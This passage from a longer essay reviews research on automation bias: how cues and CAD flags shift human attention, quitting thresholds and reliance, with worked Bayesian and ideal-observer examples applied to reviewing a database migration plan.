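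A case without flags is not a neutral cue, though, because the absence of a flag is itself a reason to be less suspicious.

### Costs without limited attention

Posner and colleagues compare attention to a single spotlight. People notice things faster inside the beam, so a cue that directs it to the wrong place leaves the target outside it. They also considered a simpler explanation, that volunteers might see both sides equally well but demand less evidence before responding to the likely side and more before responding to the unlikely one.

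Miguel Eckstein, Steven Shimozaki and colleagues developed a precise version of this alternative in the early 2000s. They considered an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of imperfect evidence and sees all the locations at once with equal clarity. Even this observer does worse after invalid cues.

To see why, suppose that a faint target is present on half of the trials, always in one of two locations. Each location gives the observer some noisy evidence. Let L be the likelihood ratio for a location, which is how probable that evidence would be if the target were there, divided by how probable it would be if the location were empty. An L of 3 favours a target by three to one, and an L below 1 counts against a target. With a cue that is 80% valid, the likelihood ratio for the whole display is

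W = 0.8 × L(cued) + 0.2 × L(uncued)

Each location's weight is the prior probability that a target, if present, is there. With more locations, the rule has one term for each. Because targets are present half the time, an observer maximizes accuracy by reporting a target whenever W is above 1.

Now take a trial on which the target's location gives an L of 3 and the empty location gives 0.4:

- Valid cue: W = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.48, so the observer reports a target.
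- Neutral cue: W = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.70, so the observer reports a target.
- Invalid cue: W = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.92, so the observer misses it.

The observer had the same evidence each time. After the invalid cue, the good evidence came from a place where targets are rare, so the observer discounted it.

The table shows results over many trials, assuming that the evidence at each location follows a normal curve and that a target raises the average by two standard deviations (a d′ of 2 for a single location). These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured in an experiment.

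| Cue validity | Hits, valid cue | Hits, invalid cue | Hits, all targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 79% | 79% | 79% | 19% |
| 60% | 81% | 77% | 79% | 19% |
| 80% | 83% | 67% | 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 84% | 46% | 82% | 16% |

As the cue becomes more reliable, accuracy at the uncued location falls much faster than accuracy at the cued location rises. When the cue is correct 95% of the time, the observer misses more than half of the targets at the uncued location but is still more accurate overall than with no cue. A high miss rate on unflagged errors therefore does not by itself show that a reviewer is using the flags badly.

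This depends on the weights being right. If the observer keeps using the weights for a 95% valid cue after the validity drops to 50%, hits fall to about 65%, below the 79% the same observer would achieve with no cue. Something similar may have happened to the mammography readers in the 2004 study, who didn't know that CAD would mark far fewer of the cancers than they were used to.

The model also shows that a higher d′ for cued targets doesn't by itself prove that people saw them better, unless the experiment can assign false alarms to locations. In the 80% row, the formulas give a d′ of about 1.9 for cued targets and 1.4 for uncued ones, though the evidence was equally good at both locations. The difference arises because both calculations use the same false-alarm rate, since nobody knows which location prompted an observer to report a target on an empty display.

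### Is there a limit as well?

An ideal observer performs worse after invalid cues even without limited attention, but real people's attention may also be limited. Posner and colleagues tested for a limit by telling volunteers about two likely places at once. Of four lights in a row, one came on in 65% of trials, a second in 25%, and the other two in about 5% each. An observer who can weight every location freely should respond faster to the 25% light than to the 5% lights, wherever the 25% light is. Volunteers did so when it was next to the 65% light. When another light lay between the two, they responded to the 25% light about as slowly as to the 5% lights.

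This suggests that people can't easily attend to two separate places at once, but two problems weaken the evidence. In two repetitions, the 25% light had an advantage of 16 ms when it was next to the most likely light and 5 ms when it was not, but this difference was not statistically significant. The volunteers also had to remember the second location over several blocks of trials, because they found two cues per trial too difficult. The earlier experiment with lights had shown that people benefit little from a location they have to keep in mind for a whole block.

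Response errors give mixed support to the idea that people demand less evidence at a cued location. In a pilot experiment, volunteers had to press a key for digits and do nothing for letters. They often pressed it for letters at the cued location. Mammography readers made a similar mistake when they rated harmless features as suspicious because CAD had marked them. But when Posner and colleagues added a second key for letters, so that volunteers had to identify what they saw, people still responded faster at the cued location and made no more errors there than elsewhere. A lower standard of evidence should have produced more errors.

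Recordings of brain activity are harder to explain by weighting alone. Luck and colleagues (1994) found stronger sensory responses to attended stimuli and weaker responses to unattended ones. The two effects appeared in different neural responses, so they may have separate causes. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys in which two objects fell within the area that a single brain cell responds to. Normally the cell's activity was close to the average of its responses to each object alone. When the monkey attended to one object, the cell responded almost as if the other were not there. So attention seems to change the evidence itself, as well as how much weight people give it.

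The fix depends on why reviewers miss unflagged errors. If they give the flags too much weight, telling them accurately what the flags cover might be enough. If the flags also leave them with poorer evidence about the unflagged material, they would need to examine that material separately, even if they understood the software well.

### Uncued targets that mattered more

In Posner's task all targets are equally important, so it makes sense to favour the likely location. Researchers at the University of Illinois studied a case where the uncued target was more important. They were working for the US Army on helmet-mounted displays, which can overlay a cue on the wearer's view of the terrain.

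In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), participants searched a simulated landscape for military targets. The display cued some of the targets they expected. Occasionally the scene also contained an unexpected, uncued nuclear device, which they were supposed to report before anything else. Cueing helped participants find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device.

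This experiment is closer to flagged review than Posner's task is, because a correct cue harmed performance. In Posner's experiments, a cue did harm only when it pointed to an empty location. Here the cue pointed to a real target while the same scene contained a second, more serious one. The same problem can arise in reviewing a plan if the checker correctly flags a minor formatting fault in one step but misses a step that deletes customer records. Part of the loss may come from people stopping their search once they find the cued target, which is a different mechanism from attending to the wrong place.

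The weighting rule justifies this loss less easily than it justifies the costs in Posner's task, because it maximises the number of correct answers and so treats every miss as equally bad. If missing a nuclear device is far worse than missing a tank, an observer should report a device on much weaker evidence than a tank, even where a device is improbable.

Two later studies looked at whether less reliable cues would do less harm. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets. Only some targets had cues, and the cues were either 100% or 75% reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation on the same questions, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that cueing again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected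 ones. When an unexpected target appeared with a cued object, people detected it more often if the cues were only partly reliable.

The ideal observer shows the same pattern, in which invalid cues impair performance less when fewer of the cues are valid. But someone whose attention strayed from the cues more often after learning that cues could be wrong would show it too. In either case, a more accurate checker could leave its users worse at finding the errors it still misses. Whether they miss more errors in total depends on how many the checker leaves unflagged, and how much that matters depends on how serious those errors are.

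## How flags change when a reviewer stops searching

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can seldom check a complex scene item by item. Someone who has found nothing could therefore always look again, and must give up at some point. Psychologists call this point the quitting threshold. On the simplest account, a searcher reaches it when the expected gain from looking further no longer seems worth the time.

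Suppose a reviewer searches files that each contain at most one fault. If a file has a fault, the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it in each minute of searching, so each minute without a find halves the odds that the file has one. The reviewer stops when the chance of a fault drops below 6%, because they would then have less than a 3% chance of finding one in another minute.

| Chance of a fault at the start | Minutes before giving up | Faults missed |
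|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 0 | 100% |

The reviewer applies the same rule to every file but misses a much larger share of the faults where faults are rare. If finding a fault were worth more, the reviewer would search longer and miss fewer. A reviewer who searched until the chance was below 0.1% would spend four minutes on files of the third kind and miss only 6% of their faults.

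Flags can affect when a reviewer stops searching by changing how likely a fault seems in the remaining material and by taking up time the reviewer could spend elsewhere. A flag that leads to a real fault may also make the review feel finished.

### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues measured how often people miss rare targets. According to Kunar's summary, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Researchers have replicated this low-prevalence effect many times. It is much weaker than the effect in the example above, so people evidently don't cut their searches as sharply as they would under that rule.

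Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that people miss rare targets more often because they stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. There is evidence for both causes. Rich and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target at all. Several other experiments found that c, the measure of the criterion, rose as targets became rarer. A third proposal was that people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it by mistake. This does happen, but people still miss rare targets more often even when researchers discount those slips.

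The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Evans and colleagues slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into the ordinary work of trained readers, who missed it 30% of the time.

Errors are rarer among the unflagged items than in the work as a whole. In the 40-step database plan, 5% of all steps are faulty, but only about 1.2% of the unflagged ones are. A reviewer who treats the unflagged steps as a separate list is therefore looking for errors that are about four times as rare, and could stop early on that list even if the flags had no direct effect on attention. Software that removes clearly normal cases raises the prevalence among the rest, but not by much. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe notes that if 0.4% of screened patients have the disease, removing half of all cases as clearly normal would raise the prevalence among the rest to only 0.8%.

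### Red circles on the wrong letter

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes during a search task with red circles that imitated CAD marks. When a circle was on a harmless item, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. They also looked at less of the display when there were circles. If they were giving up early, they should also have responded sooner, but they didn't. Moher and colleagues, who describe the study, add that some images had several circles, which makes the timing harder to interpret.

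A person can therefore cover less of a display without stopping sooner, for example by spending longer on the marked items.

Moher had found earlier that a conspicuous item could make people stop searching sooner and miss more targets, even though the item was never the target. The 2024 experiment tested whether marks that are sometimes right have the same effect, and whether the effect depends on how often they are right.

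The researchers excluded 13 participants for poor performance or repeated timeouts, which left 163, nearly all recruited online. Each display contained 12 rotated letters on a background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays had one T among 11 Ls, and the rest had only Ls. Participants pressed one key if they saw a T and another if they didn't.

Moher and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group never saw circles. The other two saw a red circle on every display with a T. The circle was around the T in 75% of these displays for one group and 25% for the other, and around an L in the rest. Both groups also saw a circle around an L on half of the displays without a T. They were told that a circle would sometimes be on the target, but not how often. After 50 practice trials with feedback, everyone did 300 trials without feedback.

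| | No circles | 25% condition | 75% condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, circle on it | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T, circle on an L | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Time to find the T, circle on it | 3.27 s | 2.41 s | 1.55 s |
| Time to find the T, circle on an L | 3.27 s | 3.58 s | 3.39 s |
| Time to answer "absent", circle on an L | 4.45 s | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Time to answer "absent", no circle | 4.38 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

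(The group without circles has one figure for all displays with a T. Its last two figures are for the images that did and did not have a circle in the other conditions.)

Compared with participants who had no circles, those whose circles were usually right found 21 percentage points fewer of the uncircled targets, while those whose circles were usually wrong found almost as many. Every group searched the same images, so the uncircled targets were no harder to see than the others. Kunar's 2022 experiments lacked this unaided baseline. Overall, the 75% group still found more targets than the group without circles (78% against 63%).

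### Whether the response times show early quitting

The best measure of quitting is how long people took to answer "absent" when there was no T, because only their own decision ended the search. When a circle marked an L, the 75% group answered 1.17 seconds sooner than the group without circles, while the 25% group didn't speed up.

This supports early quitting, but most of the change also appeared on displays without a circle. The 75% group answered those 0.85 seconds sooner, so the circle itself accounts for only about 0.3 seconds. Moher and colleagues therefore suggest that people search less in general when circles are usually right, and quit a little sooner still when they see one.

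None of the displays without circles contained a T, so anyone who noticed this could safely answer "absent" at once. Moher and colleagues doubt that participants noticed, partly because those who had should have answered faster on such displays. But the 75% group did answer faster. When asked afterwards, that group estimated that 18% of displays without a circle had contained a T. This was well above the true figure of zero but well below the 33% for all displays, so they may have partly learned the rule. That can't fully explain their faster answers, because the same rule held in the 25% condition, where nobody sped up.

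The analysis of times is also limited to correct answers, so it leaves out the most important trials, those in which a circle was on an L and the participant missed the T. The evidence for a link between quitting early and missing targets comes from the times on displays with no target.

A stricter criterion is an alternative explanation that doesn't fit the accuracy figures well. The published d′ and c for the group without circles imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the 75% group had discriminated equally well and found only 42% of targets because its criterion was stricter, its false-alarm rate would have been about 1%, but it was 4% on displays with a circle. Some of these false alarms may have come from mistaking the circled L for a T, though, which could hide a stricter criterion for the other letters.

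It was reasonable for the 75% group to search less after checking a circled L. By the design of the experiment, the chance that the display still contained a T was then 20%, compared with 33% for a display in the condition without circles. In the 25% condition, it was 43%. Participants estimated the chances in the two circle conditions fairly well, at 23% and 37%. (The paper gives the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including the ones where it was on the T.) People seem to have adjusted their searches only when a T became less likely. The 25% group had more reason to keep looking than people without circles, but neither its search times nor its hit rate on uncircled targets rose noticeably.

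Russell and Kunar used similar marks but found a different pattern. People answered faster when there was no mark than when a mark was on a harmless item. In most of their trials, only 2% of displays contained a target. Moher and colleagues suggest that people learned how rarely each kind of display contained one, and still relied on this in a shorter session with more targets. Targets are also rare in real screening, so a misplaced flag there may shorten the search less than having no flag.

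### Finding one fault and missing another

Each of Moher's displays contained at most one target, but an X-ray or a plan can contain several. Finding the first can make a person less likely to find the second. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that readers feel satisfied after finding something and stop looking. Many psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. The effect can occur without a conspicuous mark. Moher and colleagues cite research by Berbaum and colleagues on chest X-rays as an example of early quitting that depends on how many abnormalities are present.

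Flags could make the problem worse, because a correct flag makes finding the first fault quick and certain. In the database plan, the checker flags exactly one of two faults 32% of the time. An engineer who confirms that fault has a reason to send the plan back and may see little point in reading the remaining steps. But flags could also help, since an engineer who finds the first fault quickly has more time and energy left to look for the second.

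To tell whether a flag adds to satisfaction of search, researchers need to compare how often people find the same unflagged error in three versions of a case: with no other error, with a second unflagged error, and with a second error that is flagged. A drop in detection from the first version to the second would be ordinary satisfaction of search, and any further drop in the third would be due to the flag. The Army-funded experiments with the nuclear device come closer to this design than Moher's do, because a correct cue appeared alongside a second, more serious target.

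If finding one error makes a reviewer miss others (satisfaction of search), the reviewer should be most careful after confirming a flag. Moher's results suggest that a misplaced flag calls for care after the reviewer dismisses it.

### Two eye-tracking studies with opposite results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI support. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, did the same with chest X-rays, using boxes that imitated the output of a CAD system. The correct boxes came from annotations supplied with the X-rays, and a radiologist placed the incorrect ones by hand. In both studies, radiologists looked at lesions for longer when the images were marked, but the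 marks had opposite effects on how much of the rest of the image their gaze covered.

| | Gommers and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 | 3 |
| Cases analysed | 150 women, 75 with cancer | 96 X-rays, each with one correctly boxed lesion |
| Area covered | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | Rose by 10.5 percentage points of the lungs |
| Time looking at the lesion | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 s | Rose by 1.3 s |
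| Time before first looking at it | No clear change | Fell by 1.3 s |
| Total reading time | No clear change (29.4 and 30.8 s) | Rose by 4.9 s |

The radiologists reading mammograms took about the same time as before, so the extra second they spent on the lesion left less time for the rest of the image. Similarly, people in the 2012 experiment covered less of the image without responding sooner. The radiologists reading chest X-rays took longer, so they could study the box and still cover more of the lungs.

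Part of the extra time may be due to the order of the sessions. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first, then without them at least two weeks later. By then they knew the task, and perhaps some of the images, so they may have worked faster. But CAD also lengthened reading in an eye-tracking study of colon CT scans, although it drew readers to polyps sooner, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015).

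The boxes on the chest X-rays were also visible from the start, whereas the captions in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) show that the mammogram readers switched the markers on themselves. They viewed more of the breast before doing so than afterwards, according to *Sharper Screening*, a trade summary of the study. They may have searched in their usual way and then used the markers mainly to check particular spots. However, an on-demand display doesn't guarantee a full first search. In an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, described by Kunar, people covered less of an image before seeing CAD marks than they did when no marks were coming.

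The two studies also measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each place where the eyes came to rest, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze crossed, even without stopping. Moving back and forth between a box and the rest of the image would increase the second measure more than the first.

Readers in the mammogram study were more accurate overall with AI support, despite their lower coverage. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Radiology researchers divide missed lesions into those the reader never looked at, looked at only briefly, or examined and dismissed. *Sharper Screening* reports no significant difference in any of these with AI support. If lower coverage had led readers to overlook many cancers, the number of missed lesions they never looked at should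 have risen.

But readers could have stopped searching sooner on some mammograms and later on others, with little change in the average time. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them read clearly normal cases faster, while high scores prompted a second look. The averages also don't separate the cancers that the AI marked from those it missed.

### Lesions without a correct box

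The main analysis of the chest X-rays can't show whether a flag leads readers to miss unflagged lesions, because each X-ray in it had only one lesion, which was correctly boxed. The readers' wider coverage of the images shows that a correct box doesn't necessarily stop people from looking elsewhere. The analysis doesn't show whether they searched as widely when the lesion had no box.

The radiologists also read 24 X-rays on which the lesion had no correct box. Half of these had no box at all and half had one in the wrong place. The numbers of lesions they found can be worked out from the published accuracy figures:

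| Lesions found, out of 24 | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 13 | 11 |

Two of the radiologists did slightly better on these lesions in the session with boxes, but Radiologist 2 missed almost all of them. This reader went along with the boxes, or their absence, on about 95% of all the X-rays. Yet the same reader's median coverage of the lesions that the software boxed correctly rose from 47% to 53%. Three readers are too few to estimate how common this pattern is.

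Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked readers' eyes on cancers that AI had missed. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also made fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot), down from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

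In comments quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the authors interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. The difference is small, about one fixation fewer in 30 seconds, and a rate per second can't show whether readers stopped sooner. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 for cases with four or more. Readers stopping sooner when nothing is flagged would explain this difference, but the cases with many prompts may also have been harder.

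The session with AI always came second, so familiarity could explain some of the change. But familiarity should have affected all the cases, and Hall reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers fixated.

One fewer fixation seems too small a change to explain a 32-point loss. Readers also called back fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly flagged, which raised their median specificity on these cases from 21% to 39%. So they may have looked at many of the missed cancers and judged them not suspicious enough for a callback.

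## How reviewers read the absence of a flag

An engineer who notices a slightly odd but unflagged step in the database plan can query it or let it pass, assuming the checker would have flagged a real fault. Mammography readers face the same choice. Alberdi and colleagues cite fieldwork by Hartswood and colleagues (2003), who saw readers use the absence of a mark as evidence for not calling a patient back. The device's label warned that a missing mark should not dissuade users from following up their own findings.

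Reviewers have some reason to read the absence of a flag as a sign that a case is normal. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) point out in *Automation bias in medical decision making* that cases without marks are nearly always normal.

### How much a missing flag should reassure

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of reassurance. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a step is faulty divided by the chance that it is sound:

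odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The checker flags 80% of faulty steps and 10% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80% / 10%, or 8, for a flag and 20% / 90%, or about 0.22, for no flag. A typical step starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, which leads to the same 30% with a flag and 1.2% without one as before. A step that already looks odd to the engineer starts higher:

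| Engineer's own estimate | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 80% | 97% | 47% |

Suppose a step is worth querying if it has more than a 10% chance of being faulty. Without a checker, the engineer should query a step that they think has a 30% chance of being faulty. If a checker has not flagged that step, the chance falls to 9%, and the engineer can reasonably let it pass. A step that they initially put at 50% is worth querying even without a flag, because its chance of being faulty stays above 10%.

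This assumes that the checker detects the faults that make the engineer hesitate as well as it detects others. It may be worse at them, since faults that are hard for people to detect are often hard for software too. If it catches only 40% of the faults in doubtful-looking steps, a missing flag lowers the engineer's estimate from 30% to 22%, and they should query the step after all.

The absence of a flag gives no reassurance about a kind of fault that the checker cannot detect. Suppose that 1% of steps delete records that the company must keep by law, and that the checker has no information about this law. It flags these steps no more often than sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Another 4% of steps have other kinds of faults, and the checker flags 97.5% of those, so it still flags 80% of all faulty steps. Among unflagged steps, the rate of other faults falls from 4% to about 0.1%,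 but the rate of unlawful deletions stays at about 1%.

An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a step breaks this law should therefore still think so when there is no flag. Someone who knows only the checker's average coverage of 80% would wrongly apply it to an error the checker can't detect, lower the estimate to 9%, and let the step pass.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance, which means taking no action as long as there is no warning. An engineer who queries step 12 because it has a flag is complying, and one who accepts step 31 because it has no flag is relying. Reliance can be sensible, but it becomes over-reliance when the engineer's own judgment would have done better.

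On Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how many of the flagged items are faulty, and reliance on how many of the unflagged items are sound. Both change if the checker gets worse:

| Checker | Flagged steps that are faulty | Unflagged steps that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of faulty steps, 10% of sound ones | 30% | 1.2% |
| Flags 80% of faulty steps, 40% of sound ones | 10% | 1.7% |
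| Flags 40% of faulty steps, 10% of sound ones | 17% | 3.4% |

So extra false flags should mainly reduce compliance, while extra misses should reduce both.

Studies disagree on whether false alarms and misses have separate effects on compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In the version published in 2007, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), also found that false alarms affect reliance. However, in two experiments with simulated unmanned aircraft, the two responses were fairly independent, and in another study each type of error affected both.

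Outside the laboratory, reviewers may not find out what the tool missed. The engineer discovers a false flag as soon as they check the step, but learns of a missed fault only if they spot it unaided or the migration goes wrong. Alberdi and colleagues cite research showing that people's trust in a tool falls sharply once they notice its errors. The mammography readers in the 2004 study don't seem to have noticed CAD's errors, even though it was missing a larger share of the cancers than in the original trial.

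An experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues also describe, suggests that reviewers do not always rely less on flags when the flags are less accurate. Seven radiologists read mammograms with marks of varying quality, and they missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate. Radiologists who had adapted to the worse marks should have searched those areas more carefully, but the additional false marks may have distracted them.

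### Radiologists who ignored correct marks

Radiologists often gain little from CAD because they dismiss its correct marks. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) used 300 mammograms, 66 from women whose cancers radiologists had missed in ordinary practice and the rest from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. The radiologists in the study ignored more than two-thirds of the CAD marks that correctly identified a cancer.

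Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* gives more detail on the research from a 2006 conference talk. Eight radiologists rated each case unaided, then again after seeing CAD's marks. They were twice as likely to dismiss a correct mark if the cancer was visible in two X-ray views but CAD had marked it in only one. They seem to have treated the missing mark in one view as evidence against the mark in the other.

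The radiologists did benefit somewhat. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*, their sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, but the number of healthy women they would have called back also rose, from 76 to 85 out of 234. They correctly ignored most of the roughly 600 false marks.

A reader can dismiss too many marks and still rely too much on the absence of marks. With two false marks per woman and cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, a radiologist in a screening clinic sees over 200 false marks for each woman with cancer. The radiologist therefore has good reason to doubt any one mark, and equally good reason to think that a case with no marks is healthy. Health Imaging's *AJR* quotes Nishikawa and colleagues' estimate that a radiologist may have to read several thousand screening mammograms before finding computer-aided detection (CAD) useful. Readers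 who ignore marks don't necessarily search the unmarked areas more carefully.

The high rate of dismissal partly reflects the choice of cases. Radiologists had already missed every cancer in the set once, so many of the correct marks probably pointed to something that looked harmless. In CADET II, a British screening trial, readers using CAD called back 160 of 201 cancer patients and ignored correct marks in only 16, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*. But the 201 include patients whose cancers the readers would have caught without CAD.

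### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested people who could have checked the software against accurate instruments at any time. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into the red.

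Half of the students had an automated monitor that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and showed which button to press. The other half had no monitor. The experimenters warned the students with the monitor that it could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

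| | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses, 88 events the monitor got right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(In the first row, any response at all counted as noticing the event. Skitka's discussion says that students with the monitor were 65% accurate on these six events, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, which also fits their total score.)

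The abstract of the 1999 article says that students without the monitor did better. That is true of the unannounced events but not of the whole task.

This is much cleaner evidence of harm than the mammography studies provide, because both groups faced the same events and the unaided group noticed almost all of them. But it shows a different kind of failure. A gauge in the red is unambiguous, so the students probably missed it because they had stopped checking the gauges often enough, not because they saw a doubtful reading and let it pass.

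The students underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility did miss more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). Psychologists call these misses omission errors, and they call it a commission error when someone follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Students with the monitor made an average of 3.9 commission errors out of a possible six.

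In Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, pairs made about as many omission errors as people working alone. Training about such errors did not reduce them either.

Studies of accountability have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful people already. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so asking reviewers whether they checked something is not a reliable test.

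In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students. Those held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for, and professional pilots may already feel responsible enough that an experimenter's instructions add little.

### Complacency and sensible sampling

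*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) explains these errors mainly in terms of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey define "complacency" as checking an automated system less than some appropriate standard requires, so that performance visibly suffers. It usually occurs when people have other tasks to attend to, such as the joystick task in Skitka's experiment. They define "automation bias" as the tendency to rely on the software's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, which leads to both omission and commission errors.

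Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, because someone who follows bad advice has often paid too little attention to the contrary evidence. People sometimes look at that evidence without taking it in, while others take it in and then discount it. A long period without noticeable failures makes the problem worse, because people who check less and suffer no consequences learn to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices are vulnerable, and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

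Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to the term "complacency". As Alberdi and colleagues note, he argued that people who use it blame the operator when the fault often lies in the tool. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that someone who rarely checks a reliable source may be checking it as often as they should. Even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures, so missed failures alone don't prove complacency.

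The database plan shows how this can happen. Suppose that reading an unflagged step takes two minutes and that the engineer notices half of the faults they read. If 1.2% of these steps have faults, the engineer would have to read about 170 steps for each fault they found, which would take nearly six hours. If repairing a fault later takes one hour, they should skip the unflagged steps, even though they will miss every fault in them. They should read every unflagged step if a fault could destroy customer records.

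Parasuraman and Manzey's definition allows for this, because it counts reduced checking as complacency only if the checking falls below an appropriate standard. That standard is hard to set. Skitka's experiment gives little sign that the students made a sensible trade. Those with the monitor checked their instruments less but did not follow the target significantly better, and they found the task just as difficult. Those without it noticed nearly all of the same six events while doing the same joystick task.

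### Wrong ratings and misread probabilities

Some software rates every case, so it can give a falsely reassuring rating instead of just failing to flag a problem. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong ratings affect 27 radiologists, as Inside Precision Medicine reports. For 50 mammograms, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, then chose one themselves from the standard categories for breast findings. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

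Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the automated suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. These drops are not measured against unaided reading, so the harm from a wrong suggestion could be considerably smaller than they are. A wrong suggestion can also be too high a category, which is more like a false flag than a missing one.

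Experience seems to make people less likely to follow automated flags. Health Imaging reports a similar pattern in Nishikawa's study, where less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks and got more help from CAD. But experience may not keep people from relying too much on the absence of a warning. In one of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

People also have trouble interpreting the software's results. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 radiologists estimated the chance that a woman had cancer without seeing her mammogram. For each case, they learned how common cancer was in a group of patients, how often the software detected cancer, how often it raised false alarms and whether it had marked this mammogram positive or negative.

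After a negative result, the correct estimate of the chance of cancer was never more than 5%. In half of the combinations tested, the software detected every cancer, so a negative result meant no chance of cancer. The radiologists still estimated too high a chance. Across positive and negative results together, they overestimated by an average of 30 percentage points. Prevalence had no significant effect on their estimates, though it should have had a large one.

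Twenty-five people with no medical training made similar mistakes. They chose to call back 38% of the patients the software had cleared, including many who could not have had cancer according to the figures they were shown.

The experiment is better evidence that people misunderstand the probabilities than that they distrust negative results. These people seemed less reassured by the absence of a warning than they should have been, but when the correct answer is close to zero, almost any confusion will raise the average estimate. The experiment also left out the X-ray, so it can't show how closely a radiologist would examine one with no flag.

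Skitka's students also gave too low a figure when asked how well their software performed, yet they still relied on it to monitor the gauges. People can evidently over-rely on software without overestimating it.

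## When flags raise or lower the total number of errors found

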